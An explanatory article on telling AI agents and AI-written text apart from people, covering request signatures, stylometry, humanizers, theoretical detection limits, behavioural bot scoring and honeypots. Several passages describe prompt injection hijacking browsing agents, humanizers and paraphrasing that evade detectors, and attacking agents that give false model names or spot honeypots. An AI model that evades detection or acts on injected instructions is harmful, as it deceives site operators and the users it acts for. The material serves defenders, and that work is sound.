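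If the developer of a closed model switches to a cheaper one without announcing it, the reference and the relay will change together and still match. Gao and colleagues point out that an auditor can at least detect such a change by running the same two-sample test on old and new answers from one service.

### What a signature proves

A website can check a visiting AI agent's cryptographic signature, if the agent's operator provides one, but it can't ask the agent 250 questions before serving it. Web Bot Auth, the scheme for signing agents' requests, builds on HTTP message signatures, a general standard for signing parts of a web request.

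The operator keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. For each request, the agent's software lists the parts it will sign and calculates a signature over them. In Web Bot Auth, the signed parts include the name of the website, the time of signing, an expiry time and an identifier for the key. The website's check fails if anyone has changed a signed part, but it doesn't detect changes to parts that aren't on the list.

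The signature covers the site's name, so a signature copied from one site won't work on another. On the same site, a copied signature works only until it expires. If the signature includes a one-time number, the site can prevent reuse altogether by recording the numbers already used.

A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the private key signed those parts of the request, for that site and that period. A site can verify this from a single request, and forging a signature without the key is practically impossible. No behavioral test is nearly as certain. However, the signer may have stolen the key, and an honest operator can replace the model behind an agent and keep signing with the same key.

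Trusted hardware could help customers check which model a provider is running. Some recent NVIDIA chips can run a model in a sealed area and issue a signed statement of which software and weights are running there. When Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B this way, it produced about 3% fewer tokens per second with 64 simultaneous requests, and 15% fewer with a single request. For this to work, the provider has to agree to it, someone has to publish a checksum of the right weights, and customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

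Adoption of signed requests was still partial in 2026. Cloudflare's Signed Agents program lets websites route and rate-limit agents that identify themselves, according to Choudhary and colleagues. According to Wang and colleagues, bot-detection companies have begun to support Web Bot Auth, but the scheme is voluntary and some browsing agents don't identify themselves. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence of what a visitor is, since the visitor could be a human, an honest agent whose operator hasn't adopted the scheme, or a malicious bot.

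A signature also doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave properly. Wang and colleagues mention prompt injection, in which a malicious web page contains instructions that the agent mistakes for its user's. A hijacked agent would still be the agent it claims to be, running the right model, and its requests on the attacker's behalf would have valid signatures.

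## Disguised writing style and the theoretical limits of text detection

A forum post normally has no signature, so site operators have to rely on the text to identify who wrote it. But a writer can hide their own style (obfuscation), imitate someone else's, or have a model rewrite the text. People do this to protect their anonymity as well as to deceive.

### Volunteers who disguised their writing

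For *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012), Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt had 45 people who were not professional writers each submit at least 6,500 words of their ordinary formal writing and then write two new passages. In one, they described their neighborhood while trying to hide their style. In the other, they narrated their day in the style of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*, after reading a 2,500-word sample. The whole task took about an hour.

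The researchers then tried to identify the authors with three methods. When people hid their style, two of the methods did about as well as guessing, and only the one with the most features, 557, did better. Up to 67% of the imitations were attributed to McCarthy, although the 557-feature method made this mistake only about half as often as the others. Many participants hid their style by using shorter sentences and plainer words.

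Machine translation into another language and back worked less well. It typically lowered accuracy from about 65% to 50% for two of the methods and from 85% to 75% for the third, and it often garbled the meaning.

The results for disguised style may be somewhat exaggerated. The ordinary samples were essays and reports, while the disguised passages described a neighborhood. Nobody described a neighborhood in their normal style for comparison, so the change of subject may explain part of the drop.

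*Evaluation Techniques for Authorship Attribution and Obfuscation* (Altakrori, 2022) retested automatic tools for hiding style and found their reported performance "highly overstated". Translating a text into another language and back hid authors better than the specialized tools did, and preserved more of the content. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2012 result, since translation can hide authors better than weak tools do without hiding them well.

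### What a rewrite leaves of the author

*Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) says better defenses are urgently needed because social media has made it easier to collect samples of people's writing. By 2026, language models could identify some writers without any samples. Desai and colleagues tested rewriting as a defense by having Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice, with instructions to keep the content but make the style less identifiable. They then asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon to name the author.

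Rewriting helped most with the private peer reviews, where it cut accuracy by more than half. On public reviews, accuracy fell from 21–24% to about 15%. Rewriting hardly helped with research papers, where Opus's accuracy fell from 35% to 31%, or with stories, where Argon's fell from 19% to 16%.

A rewrite can replace an author's words and punctuation, but it has to keep the subject, argument and cited works for the text to serve its purpose, so a paper on a narrow topic still points to the few people who work on it. Well-known writers also remained recognizable. Opus correctly named the writer for 32 of the 34 stories by writers it rated very familiar, and for an average of 27.5 after the stories were rewritten.

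The experiment used one rewriting model and one general instruction, so other rewrites might hide authors better. Pangram labeled 770 of the public reviews as AI-generated, and the models correctly identified who wrote only 1% to 4% of these. Letting a chatbot write the whole review may therefore hide a person much better than rewriting does, though reviewers who do this may also be less well known. Both methods make the text easier to recognize as AI-written.

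### Detectors on rewritten AI text

Companies also sell "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, analyzed the output of 11 such tools from October 2026, which seven commercial detectors had scored. The detectors' average probability of human authorship ranged from 0.13 to 0.96 across the tools, and was at least 0.60 for nine of them. These averages can hide large differences between detectors.

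Pangram caught nearly all the undisguised AI text in the tests by Desai and colleagues, but it can fail on disguised text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested it on academic abstracts. Humanizing the AI text lowered Pangram's average AI score to about 0.03, and the detector missed nearly all of it.

Ordinary paraphrasing doesn't always help AI text evade detection. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), the small model Mistral-7B rewrote AI texts three times to make them sound more human, and a detector still caught 95% of them. The rewriting increased the variety of verbs, which was already higher than in human text. It also preserved only 13% of the events in the originals, by the paper's measure.

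The 11 commercial tools also each changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, many of which were sample wordings rather than actual quotations. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%.

Wang, Zhu and Chen also compared three versions of the same content: 92 passages written by US federal agencies, AI drafts that reworded these passages in a stereotypical AI style, and those drafts rewritten by an open humanizer. They measured performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher AI score than a randomly chosen human text. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last two columns show the share of machine texts each detector caught when the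 threshold allowed it to flag 5% of the human originals.

| Detector | AUROC, AI drafts | AUROC, humanized | Drafts caught | Humanized texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, a general-purpose decision model | 0.94 | 0.86 | 73% | 57% |
| RADAR, trained against a paraphraser | 0.72 | 0.65 | 4% | 5% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, based on predictability | 0.57 | 0.69 | 8% | 20% |
| Binoculars, based on predictability | 0.54 | 0.65 | 5% | 8% |
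| RoBERTa detector from the GPT-2 era | 0.44 | 0.66 | 4% | 20% |

The last four detectors missed nearly all the drafts even before humanizing, and three of them did better on the humanized versions, so humanizing doesn't explain their poor results. The drafts seem to have been hard to detect because they were AI rewrites of human text. Results from *ARB* (2026), a benchmark of matched texts, fit this explanation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars caught 91% to 94% of its directly generated AI text but only 15% to 31% of human text that a model had rewritten.

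Jev did much better, but its results are less useful in practice than they look because the researchers set the 5% threshold on the same human texts they used for the test. A site could not do that with unknown posts. With the ordinary cut-off of 0.5, Jev wrongly flagged 24% of the human originals.

### Imitating a human style

Making AI text look less like AI is different from making it look as if a particular person wrote it. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) found that general attempts to evade detection often fooled detectors based on predictability but left much of the model's style intact. A detector that compared a text's style with 100 examples of machine text had an average AUROC of 0.95 across these attempts.

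The researchers then built a rewriter that imitated individual human authors. None of the nine detectors could reliably recognize its output from a single document. Averaging a detector's scores over several documents made the output detectable again, but this took five documents for blogs and about 50 for Reddit comments. The study didn't include Pangram or the frontier models of 2026, which might need fewer documents.

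Passing as human is also easier than passing as a specific person. Mikros describes a 2025 test in which GPT-4o's imitations of literary authors resembled one another but could still be told apart from the authors' real work. Another study Mikros reviews found that models struggled to imitate ordinary people's styles from a few samples. The gap may be narrowing, since in a Japanese collection a newer OpenAI model wrote more like people than GPT-4o did.

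### A bound on every text detector

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues showed that early detectors were fragile. Repeated paraphrasing reduced the detection rate for watermarked text from 99.3% to 9.7% at a false-positive rate of 1%. They also proved a limit that applies to any possible detector that judges only the text.

The limit on detection depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between human and machine text. For any set of possible texts, a human and a machine each have some probability of producing a text in that set. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities over all possible sets. It is 0 if humans and machines produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

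In this invented example, a forum has only three kinds of message:

| Invented data | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | 50% | 40% |
| Question | 30% | 20% |
| List of tips | 20% | 40% |

Lists show the largest difference, 20 percentage points, and no combination of messages shows a larger one, so TV is 0.2. The bound is

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance between human and machine text is 0.2, a detector that scores one text of each kind can rank the two correctly at most 68% of the time (0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68).

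The proof starts from the fact that, at any threshold, a detector flags some set of texts. The share of machine text it catches is the probability that a machine text is in that set, and its false-positive rate is the probability that a human text is. By definition, these probabilities differ by at most TV, so the share caught is at most the false-positive rate plus TV. On a graph of the share caught against the false-positive rate, this ceiling starts at TV and rises in a straight line until it reaches 1. The region above it is a right triangle with legs of length 1 − TV, so the area below it is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which is another form of the bound.

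| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine text caught with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column matters more to a school or website that wants to avoid false accusations. With a TV of 0.5, the AUROC can still be fairly high, but a detector that rarely flags human text must miss about half of the machine text. Even the best possible detector may fall short of the bound. In the forum example, the highest AUROC any detector can reach is 0.61.

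Detectors that use other information can avoid this limit. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) proposes storing everything a model writes and searching that record for text similar in meaning to the text being checked. This can work even if the model writes exactly like a person, but it requires the company to keep users' conversations. Sadasivan and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing reduced this method's accuracy from 100% to below 60%. A watermark is still subject to the theorem but makes detection easier, because it increases the distance between machine text and human text.

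### Whether human and machine text converge

To conclude from the theorem that detection will fail, one must also assume that TV shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues supported this assumption with two small experiments. In one, larger networks came closer to matching an artificial language whose texts were three tokens long. In the other, larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to human web text, but the researchers had first merged the model's whole vocabulary into five groups. Because merging words can only hide differences, the true distances may have been much larger.

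GPT-2 also had only pretraining, without the tuning that gives chatbots many of their habits. According to research cited by Wang, Zhu and Chen, commercial detectors classify text from models without this tuning as human-written. A more capable chatbot could therefore remain easy to recognize because of its tuning, and different tuning might make it much harder to recognize.

The share of AI texts a detector catches, minus the share of human texts it wrongly flags, can't exceed TV, so any detector's results set a minimum for TV. In 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 0.01% of human ones. TV was therefore at least about 0.97 for documents like those in the test, so ordinary chatbot output had clearly not converged with human writing.

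This result is compatible with the theorem, which allows nearly perfect detection at that TV distance. But the result doesn't show how large TV will be for later models or disguised text. Rewriting changes the distribution of machine text, so it can reduce TV even if the model stays the same.

A detector's failure also does not prove that TV is small. On the humanized federal texts, Fast-DetectGPT's results imply a TV of at least 0.15, while Jev's imply at least 0.52. Both detectors examined the same texts, so Fast-DetectGPT was far below the theoretical limit. With only 92 human passages, these minimums are rough estimates, but the difference between them is large. General-purpose models have rapidly become better detectors since 2024, probably by picking up evidence in the text that earlier models missed.

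### Many messages from one account

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a site often has more than one text to judge. If an account's messages are independent samples from one source, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of human and machine messages approaches 1 as the collections grow. Detection is then possible in principle whenever the TV for a single message is above zero. The number of messages needed is roughly proportional to 1/TV², so a detector may need a hundred times as many messages if TV falls to a tenth of its value.

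Suppose the forum from the earlier example flags any account in which at least 30% of the messages are lists of tips. The table shows the probability of flagging four kinds of account:

| Messages (invented data) | Typical human (20% lists) | Machine (40% lists) | Half human, half machine (30% lists) | Human who likes lists (35% lists) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| 50 | 6% | 95% | 55% | 81% |
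| 100 | 1% | 99% | 54% | 88% |

A single message is weak evidence of whether a human or a machine wrote it, but a hundred messages from one account are enough to tell a typical human from a machine almost perfectly.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on real text. Giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores follow bell curves, doubling the evidence would raise 0.73 to only about 0.81, so something else in the setup probably helped. The experiment by Rivera Soto and colleagues is stronger evidence for the reply, because it used text written to evade detection.

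Messages from one account are rarely independent. An account that posts the same advertisement a hundred times supplies only one sample. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their proof to related messages, such as several on one topic, and found that detection remains possible but requires more messages.

Accounts that mix human and machine writing are harder to detect. If a machine writes a randomly chosen share π of the messages, the distance from a fully human account is π × TV per message. By the 1/TV² rule, an account that is half machine-written can take four times as many messages to detect as one that is fully machine-written, and an account that is a tenth machine-written can take a hundred times as many. If a student uses a chatbot for one essay in ten, a teacher probably won't see enough of the student's essays to detect it this way.

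Another weakness of the theory is that it treats human messages as samples from one common distribution, when each person writes in their own way. Averaging over many people cancels out individual habits, but averaging over one person's messages makes that person's habits stand out. More messages from the person who likes lists therefore make a false accusation more likely. Rivera Soto and colleagues recommend judging several documents together to reduce false accusations. This should help when an error comes from one unusual document, but not when someone's normal style resembles a chatbot's.

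Schools, conference organizers and online platforms often have enough of a person's earlier writing to compare new work with it instead. That would protect the person who likes lists, provided the earlier texts are known to be their own. But O'Sullivan objects that a student's style also changes for innocent reasons.

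## How security systems use the verdict and what errors cost

A teacher who doubts an essay can talk to the student before deciding anything. A website usually has to respond to a visitor at once, and all it has is a score. Cloudflare gives every request a bot score from 1 to 99, with scores below 30 commonly meaning a bot, and its customers choose what happens at each score. They have roughly five options, which differ in what they cost a person the detector has mistaken for a machine:

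| Response | What the visitor notices | Cost to a misjudged person |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Nothing | None |
| Watch | Nothing, though the site records more | Some privacy |
| Challenge | A test or a short wait | A delay, or exclusion if they can't pass the test |
| Limit | A queue, or a cap on requests or purchases | A delay or a smaller order |
| Block | A refusal | The whole visit |

Refusing a suspected bot shows its developer that the latest version failed. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, call this the "Bot Antibiotic Problem". They announced two ways around it, which Cloudflare planned to offer towards the end of 2026. A site can block, challenge or allow suspected bots at random, or lead them into a maze of generated pages, which may include fake prices and stock levels. Fake prices seem riskier than a refusal when the suspected bot is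 really a customer, who would know they had been blocked and could complain, but wouldn't know that a price was fake.

### How Precursor scores a session

Challenges such as Turnstile check a visitor at one moment, for instance at login. A bot that passes can then do as it likes until the next check. Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026) announced a system that watches the whole visit, available from July 13, 2026. Elmore and Wolters, in *Introducing Precursor*, describe how it works:

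1. Cloudflare adds a small script to each page as the page passes through its network.
2. The script records pointer movement, keyboard activity, changes of focus (which part of the page receives the typing) and whether the page is visible. It sends these events to Cloudflare in batches.
3. On Cloudflare's servers, a set of programs called evaluators cross-check the events. For example, they check that keyboard events occur only when a text field has the focus, and that pointer activity fits the time the page was visible.
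4. The results accumulate over the session and adjust its bot score. Refreshing the page doesn't erase them.

According to Cloudflare's *Precursor* documentation, a site can run the system in two modes. Monitor mode collects signals without acting on them. In Armed mode, the signals can change the bot score and cancel the clearance a visitor earned by passing an earlier challenge, so the visitor has to pass another. The site can also require a verified session only on sensitive pages, such as the checkout.

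Elmore and Wolters base their confidence on human anatomy. People move the mouse in arcs because the hand pivots at the wrist, their hands tremble at a typical frequency, and they need a moment to react. Bot developers usually imitate this by adding random noise to the mouse's path, but that doesn't reproduce the same rhythm over a long visit. This argument applies better to scripts that fake mouse movement than to AI browsing agents. The seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested didn't fake any movement between clicks, so there was no false tremor to detect.

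Elmore and Wolters also claim that Precursor makes detection more precise and interrupts real users less often, but they give no error rates. A month later, Lee and Elmore reported 206 million evaluations in 24 hours on 73,438 zones (a zone is roughly one website's domain), or about 2,800 per zone. They found that suspicious behavior often begins in the middle of a session, and that sessions often change from human to agent and back. They don't say how often this happens or how they confirmed the changes. A person who starts to behave unusually could produce the same pattern in the scores.

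### Why Akamai treats mouse events like words

Akamai, a competitor of Cloudflare, studied traffic from the agents Comet and Atlas in August 2026. It found no mouse events in 63.2% of their requests, and only 1.0% had enough for its older detection model. Akamai built its new model for the remaining requests, about 36%, which had a few mouse events but not enough for the older model.

Its researchers compare a mouse event to a word. One word reveals little about who wrote a sentence, but the order, frequency and spacing of several words can reveal a lot. They describe an agent's "sentence" as economical, and a person's as full of detours and idle movement. The comparison also led them to use a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, and give it events instead of words.

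A transformer calculates how relevant each event is to every other event. It turns each event into three lists of numbers, called a query *q*, a key *k* and a value. The weight of event *j* for event *i* is

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where *d* is the length of the query and key lists. This is the softmax function again, so the weights add up to one. The new description of event *i* is the average of all the values, using these weights.

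Suppose a session has three events: the pointer appears at the top of the page, appears on a button, and clicks. If the click's scores for these events (the numbers inside exp) are 0, 2 and 1, the weights are 9%, 67% and 24%, so the click's new description comes mostly from the jump onto the button. Three events are enough for this calculation, but a feature such as average curvature needs a longer path to be reliable.

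In agent sessions, Akamai often saw gaps of 2,000 to 3,000 milliseconds between mouse events, which it attributes to the agent's model working out the next action. Akamai expects that adding the average and spread of these gaps to its detection model would correct some of that model's errors.

The new model relies on mouse events, so it cannot evaluate the 63.2% of requests without them. A site could treat missing mouse events as suspicious, but people on phones or using only a keyboard also send requests without them. Part of the study's traffic also came from OpenAI's Atlas. OpenAI retired that product on August 9, 2026, and moved its functions into the ChatGPT desktop app, according to *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026), a monthly report by HUMAN Security, another bot-detection company.

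### When agents are rare

A detector can be right about almost every visitor and still be wrong about most of the visitors it flags. If 1,000 of 100,000 sessions come from AI agents and the rest from people, a detector with 97% recall catches 970 of the agents. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 990 people, so only 970 of its 1,960 alarms, or 49%, are correct. At a rate of 0.01%, it flags about ten people, and 99% of its alarms are correct.

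In general, with recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and a share *b* of agents among all sessions (the base rate), the share of alarms that are correct is

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The table shows what happens to the same detector when agents are rarer.

| Agents in 100,000 sessions | Agents caught | People flagged at 1% | Alarms correct at 1% | People flagged at 0.01% | Alarms correct at 0.01% |
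|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 970 | 990 | 49% | 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 97 | 999 | 9% | 10 | 91% |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 49% |

At a fixed false-positive rate, the number of humans flagged hardly changes as agents go from 1% of sessions to 0.01%, because nearly every session is human. But there are fewer agents to catch, so precision (the share of flagged sessions that are agents) falls. A site with 10 agents per 100,000 sessions needs a false-positive rate of 0.01% to get about the same precision as a site with 1,000 has at a rate of 1%.

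Gemini 4 Carbon achieved the lower of these two false-positive rates on English text, but the browsing-agent studies involved far too few people to show that a movement detector can do the same.

The actual share of agents is uncertain. In November 2025, Akamai reported that AI bots made up nearly 1% of the bot traffic on its platform, after growing by 300% in a year. Cloudflare estimates that 57% of all web requests are automated, according to SC Media's *Cloudflare launches Precursor to track bot behavior throughout browsing sessions* (2026). Together these suggest that about 0.6% of requests come from AI bots, which is close to the first row of the table. But the two figures describe different networks, and many AI bots are scrapers, which collect text for AI companies and don't use a browser on anyone's behalf. The share also depends on how AI bots are defined. Another Akamai post, *Agentic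 AI Is Here — and It’s Shaping the Future of Bot Defense*, attributes 13% of bot traffic to them.

The share also varies between sites and pages. In August 2026, HUMAN Security found that 46% of the agent traffic it observed went to online shops and only 0.4% to financial services. Search and product pages received 80% of agent activity, while checkout and payment pages received 2.1%. People also visit checkout pages less often than product pages, so these figures don't show what share of visits to either kind of page comes from agents. Still, a bank can't assume that a detector's alarms will be as reliable on its login page as they were on a shop's site.

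Checking the same visitor repeatedly can multiply false alarms. If each check has a 1% chance of flagging a person and a site makes 20 independent checks during a visit, 18% of people will trigger at least one alarm. In practice, checks of one person aren't independent, and a system that accumulates evidence should do better than one that reacts to each check separately. But the error rate per request or per check can still be much lower than the error rate per visit, which is the rate that matters to visitors.

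### The cost of acting on an alarm

Whether 49% is good enough depends on the response. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is correct, a response is worthwhile when

p × (benefit of stopping an agent) > (1 − p) × (cost of misjudging a person)

Suppose a shop saves $10 for each unwanted agent it stops and loses $30 for each customer it turns away. Blocking then saves money only if more than 75% of alarms are correct. With the 1,960 alarms from the first example, the shop would save $9,700 and lose $29,700. If it instead used a challenge that all the customers passed, at a cost of $1 each in lost sales and annoyance, it would lose $990. Even if the challenge stopped only half of the agents, it would save $4,850, more than it cost.

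This calculation favors mild responses to uncertain alarms, which explains why vendors offer so many steps between allowing and blocking. But it doesn't account for who is affected. The 990 people may be a random sample of customers who each have one bad visit, or they may be the same people every time.

### Who gets mistaken for an agent

Akamai found that the people its model flagged were mostly visitors who opened a page, clicked one link and left. Such a visit is normal for someone who knows exactly where to click, but it leaves a short, direct record much like an agent's. A longer visit by the same person would probably correct the error. The error does little harm if the site only watches these visitors, since they are leaving anyway.

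A longer visit doesn't help people who navigate entirely by keyboard, as some blind people do. They press Tab, Enter and the arrow keys outside text fields, which would count as inconsistent under one of Precursor's cross-checks if Cloudflare applied it literally. Cloudflare presumably makes exceptions or weighs the result against other signals, but it doesn't report in the announcement or the documentation how often Precursor misjudges users of assistive technology.

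Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) acknowledges that what counts as a human pattern has changed. Its examples include a visually impaired person using a screen reader and employees whose company routes their traffic through a proxy. Password managers cause a similar problem on login pages. These cases give reason to expect errors, but they don't show how often errors occur.

An average error rate can hide such errors, as it can hide a text detector's errors with second-language writers. If 500 of the 99,000 people in the example navigate by keyboard and the detector flags all of them, its false-positive rate rises by only half a percentage point. To find these errors, a site has to test these groups separately. It also has to make sure they can complete any challenge that follows an alarm.

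### What the class leaves out

A correct verdict on whether a visitor is human doesn't reveal what the visitor intends. In Cloudflare's words, "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." The table shows five sessions at an online shop.

| Session | Human or machine | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| An agent orders groceries for its owner | Machine | No |
| An agent tries out stolen card numbers | Machine | Yes |
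| A person pays with a stolen card | Human | Yes |
| The owner of an account signs in and lets an agent check out | Both | No |
| A thief signs in with a stolen password and lets an agent check out | Both | Yes |

A detector that correctly spots the handover in the last two sessions still can't tell the sessions apart, because the agent may behave identically in both. A valid signature wouldn't help either, since it identifies only the agent's operator. Distinguishing them takes other evidence, such as whether the delivery address is new.

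Handovers may be becoming more common. In HUMAN Security's data, logins fell from 7% to 5.5% of agent activity between July and August 2026, while actions inside user accounts rose from 6.4% to 7.1%. The company suggests people prefer to sign in themselves and then let the agent manage the account. These are small changes over a single month, so the trend is far from certain.

For some purposes, however, the class is what a site needs to know. A publisher that earns money from advertising needs people to see the ads, and an agent that reads an article for its owner deprives the publisher of that income even when nobody means harm. For this reason, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that from September 15, 2026, websites newly joining Cloudflare would by default block agents and training-data crawlers on pages with ads. Search engine crawlers would still have access because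 they send visitors back.

Blocking of agents is increasing. HUMAN Security reports that its customers blocked 21.9% of agent traffic in August 2026, the highest share so far. This figure covers only agents that the company recognized, and it doesn't show how many of the blocked agents were shopping for someone who would have paid.

### Limiting actions instead of visitors

A site that worries about harmful actions can limit the actions themselves, whoever performs them. Suppose a concert promoter wants to keep resellers from buying up tickets. It could ban agents or allow at most four tickets per payment card:

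| Buyer | Ban on agents | Four tickets per card |
|---|---|---|
| Agent buying two tickets for its owner | Blocked | Gets two |
| Person buying 40 tickets with one card | Gets 40 | Gets four |
| Reseller's agent using ten cards | Blocked, if detected | Gets 40 |

A promoter's limit on ticket purchases per card applies equally to the card's owner and the owner's agent, and a detector's errors don't affect it. But a reseller with ten cards can get around the limit, so the promoter might combine it with a detector that flags many similar purchases.

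Sites can limit purchases by counting them per card or account. For ordinary page views, they often count requests per network address, although many people can share one address. Cloudflare gives the example of a site that allows each client ten requests per second but allows 100 from an address it believes several users share. If the site underestimates how many people share the address, it slows down innocent visitors. An attacker with thousands of addresses can stay below the limit at each one.

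Agents that run on an operator's servers make counting harder because the site sees the agent but not its user. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes one answer, the Hashed User ID, which Cloudflare presented in November 2026. This identifier lets a site act against one abusive account without shutting out the agent's other users. If the operator supplies the identifiers, the site has to trust the operator not to give an abusive user a new one. Cloudflare also announced a coalition to develop open standards for agents that act on a user's behalf. Cloudflare sells such controls, so it would benefit from their adoption.

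Anonymous tokens are an alternative for visitors who don't want to be identified. With Privacy Pass, a browser passes a check once and receives tokens to present to websites later. A token shows that its holder passed, but sites can't link it to other tokens or to the original check. A site can ask for one token per action to limit how many actions a visitor can take. Cloudflare points out that if a visitor receives 100 tokens and misbehaves after using two, nobody can cancel the other 98. Newer designs such as Anonymous Credit Tokens are meant to let visitors prove a good history with a site without revealing who they are.

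Tokens could also become a way to exclude people. A system that can prove a visitor passed a test could be extended to prove that the visitor has an approved device, which would shut out anyone with an older or unusual one. Cloudflare itself acknowledges this risk and argues that development should stop if approval by particular device makers becomes the only accepted proof.

### Catching a stolen account

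Behavioral biometrics can check after login whether the person using an account is still its owner. This is continuous authentication, a modern version of Yampolskiy's check on stolen poker accounts. One reason to use it is that other evidence is easy to steal, while the way a person types is harder to copy. Bara, Tariq and Hengartner (2026), in *Finding Behavioural Biometrics Scripts on the Web Using Dynamic Taint Analysis*, cite an attack in which a fake login page captures the victim's password and browser fingerprint, and the attacker then copies both.

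*Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (Dibya, Minar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two levels. The first checks how the user types a password and has an equal error rate of 3.77%. The second keeps checking while the user types freely, which is harder because the text is different every time, and has an equal error rate of 10.05%. At a threshold that accepts 5% of impostors, the second level accepts 83.53% of genuine samples and rejects about one in six.

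These errors are much more serious because stolen accounts are rare. Suppose 10 of a bank's 10,000 sessions involve a stolen account, and the bank checks each session once with the second-level threshold. It would catch nine or ten thieves and wrongly suspect about 1,645 owners. A 2016 system for mouse movements, which Bara and colleagues cite, wrongly accepted 1.18% of impostors and wrongly rejected 1.96% of genuine users. At those rates, the bank would still suspect 196 owners to catch ten thieves. Neither system is accurate enough to lock accounts by itself, but either could help the bank decide when to ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code from the owner's phone.

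Dibya and colleagues tested the two levels on separate public datasets, so nobody went through both. The impostors in such tests are also normally other people. An AI agent that takes over an account may paste everything, which leaves no typing to compare with the owner's profile. The bank could treat the lack of typing as suspicious, but then an owner who lets an agent use the account would trigger the same alarm as a thief.

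### Decoys for attacking agents

A honeypot is a decoy computer system that looks worth attacking. Customers have no reason to visit it, so a security team doesn't have to separate a few attackers from many customers, as it would on an ordinary website. The team can concentrate on finding out what is attacking.

The first honeypots for language-model attackers, from late 2024, used prompt injection, hiding instructions in the decoy that tricked an attacking agent into revealing itself or sabotaging its own work. This has become less dependable as developers train models to ignore such instructions. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) replaced the hidden instructions with requirements that seem to belong to the service. In one decoy, an agent must name the model it runs on and write required text, such as a change record, before it can get a set of access keys.

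These requirements make models behave as differently from one another as possible. Pasquini and colleagues score each requirement by the average total variation distance (TV) between pairs of attackers, the same quantity that limits text detectors. The designer of a honeypot can increase TV by asking better questions, but a forum's operator has to accept the TV of whatever its users post.

To identify the model, the system first checks the name the agent gave. If that isn't usable, it compares n-gram frequencies in the agent's text with stored averages for each known model and picks the closest match. With 15 candidate models, this method was right 90% to 92% of the time on two decoys, compared with about 7% by chance. The researchers trained and tested it on different attacking software or different tasks, which makes the result more convincing than one from a random split.

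They also identified the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands. Some harnesses hide passwords and keys from the model by replacing them with a mask. If the decoy sends a key and the agent then tries to log in with the mask, its harness must be one that masks keys. The decoy can also delay a reply to see when the harness times out, or check whether it sends several requests at once. Each observation rules out some harnesses. With four harnesses to choose from, the system picked the right one in 92% of runs, compared with 25% by chance.

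When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the declared names became unreliable, but the writing still contained useful evidence. The system checks the name first and accepts any properly formed language model name that isn't on a blacklist, so an agent could mislead it by claiming to be a different real model, even if its writing would have exposed it. A team that expects attackers to lie would do better to rely on the writing alone.

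The results cover a fixed list of models and harnesses, and they depend on the attacker engaging with the bait. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attacking agent recognized 97% of open-source honeypots when its instructions listed typical clues, and 19% without the list. The researchers published their own code, which helps other defenders but also lets attackers study it. A correct answer identifies the attacker's software but doesn't identify the person who started it.

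### Social bots and scam chats

Social media companies have the opposite problem, because attackers try to blend in with their many genuine users. *A Modular Language-Informed Framework for Cross-Platform Bot Detection* (Dinga, 2025) combines three text classifiers to find AI-written posts on Reddit. Two apply simple models to word statistics such as TF-IDF, and the third uses numerical representations of a sentence's meaning. Another classifier then uses signals such as vocabulary variety, repetition and readability to detect bot accounts.

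Dinga concludes that accurate detection is possible without a list of known bot accounts. But the abstract gives no error rates, and the Reddit examples were labeled by an earlier detection process rather than taken from accounts of known origin. A classifier that agreed with those labels could be reproducing the earlier process's mistakes along with its correct verdicts. A stronger test would use bots that the researchers ran themselves, as Wang and colleagues did with browsing agents.

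The base rate matters as much here as on a shopping site. A person who lets a chatbot correct their posts isn't a social bot, and neither is a paid propagandist who writes every word by hand. A platform that wants to stop a coordinated campaign may learn more by looking for many accounts that post the same claims at the same time than by analyzing the style of any single post.

In a scam chat, the target sees only a few short messages, often too little text for a detector or a person to recognize a chatbot. Recognizing one would not protect the target much anyway, because people also run scams and many honest companies use chatbots for customer service. A request to send money to a stranger is a better warning sign than any feature of the writing.

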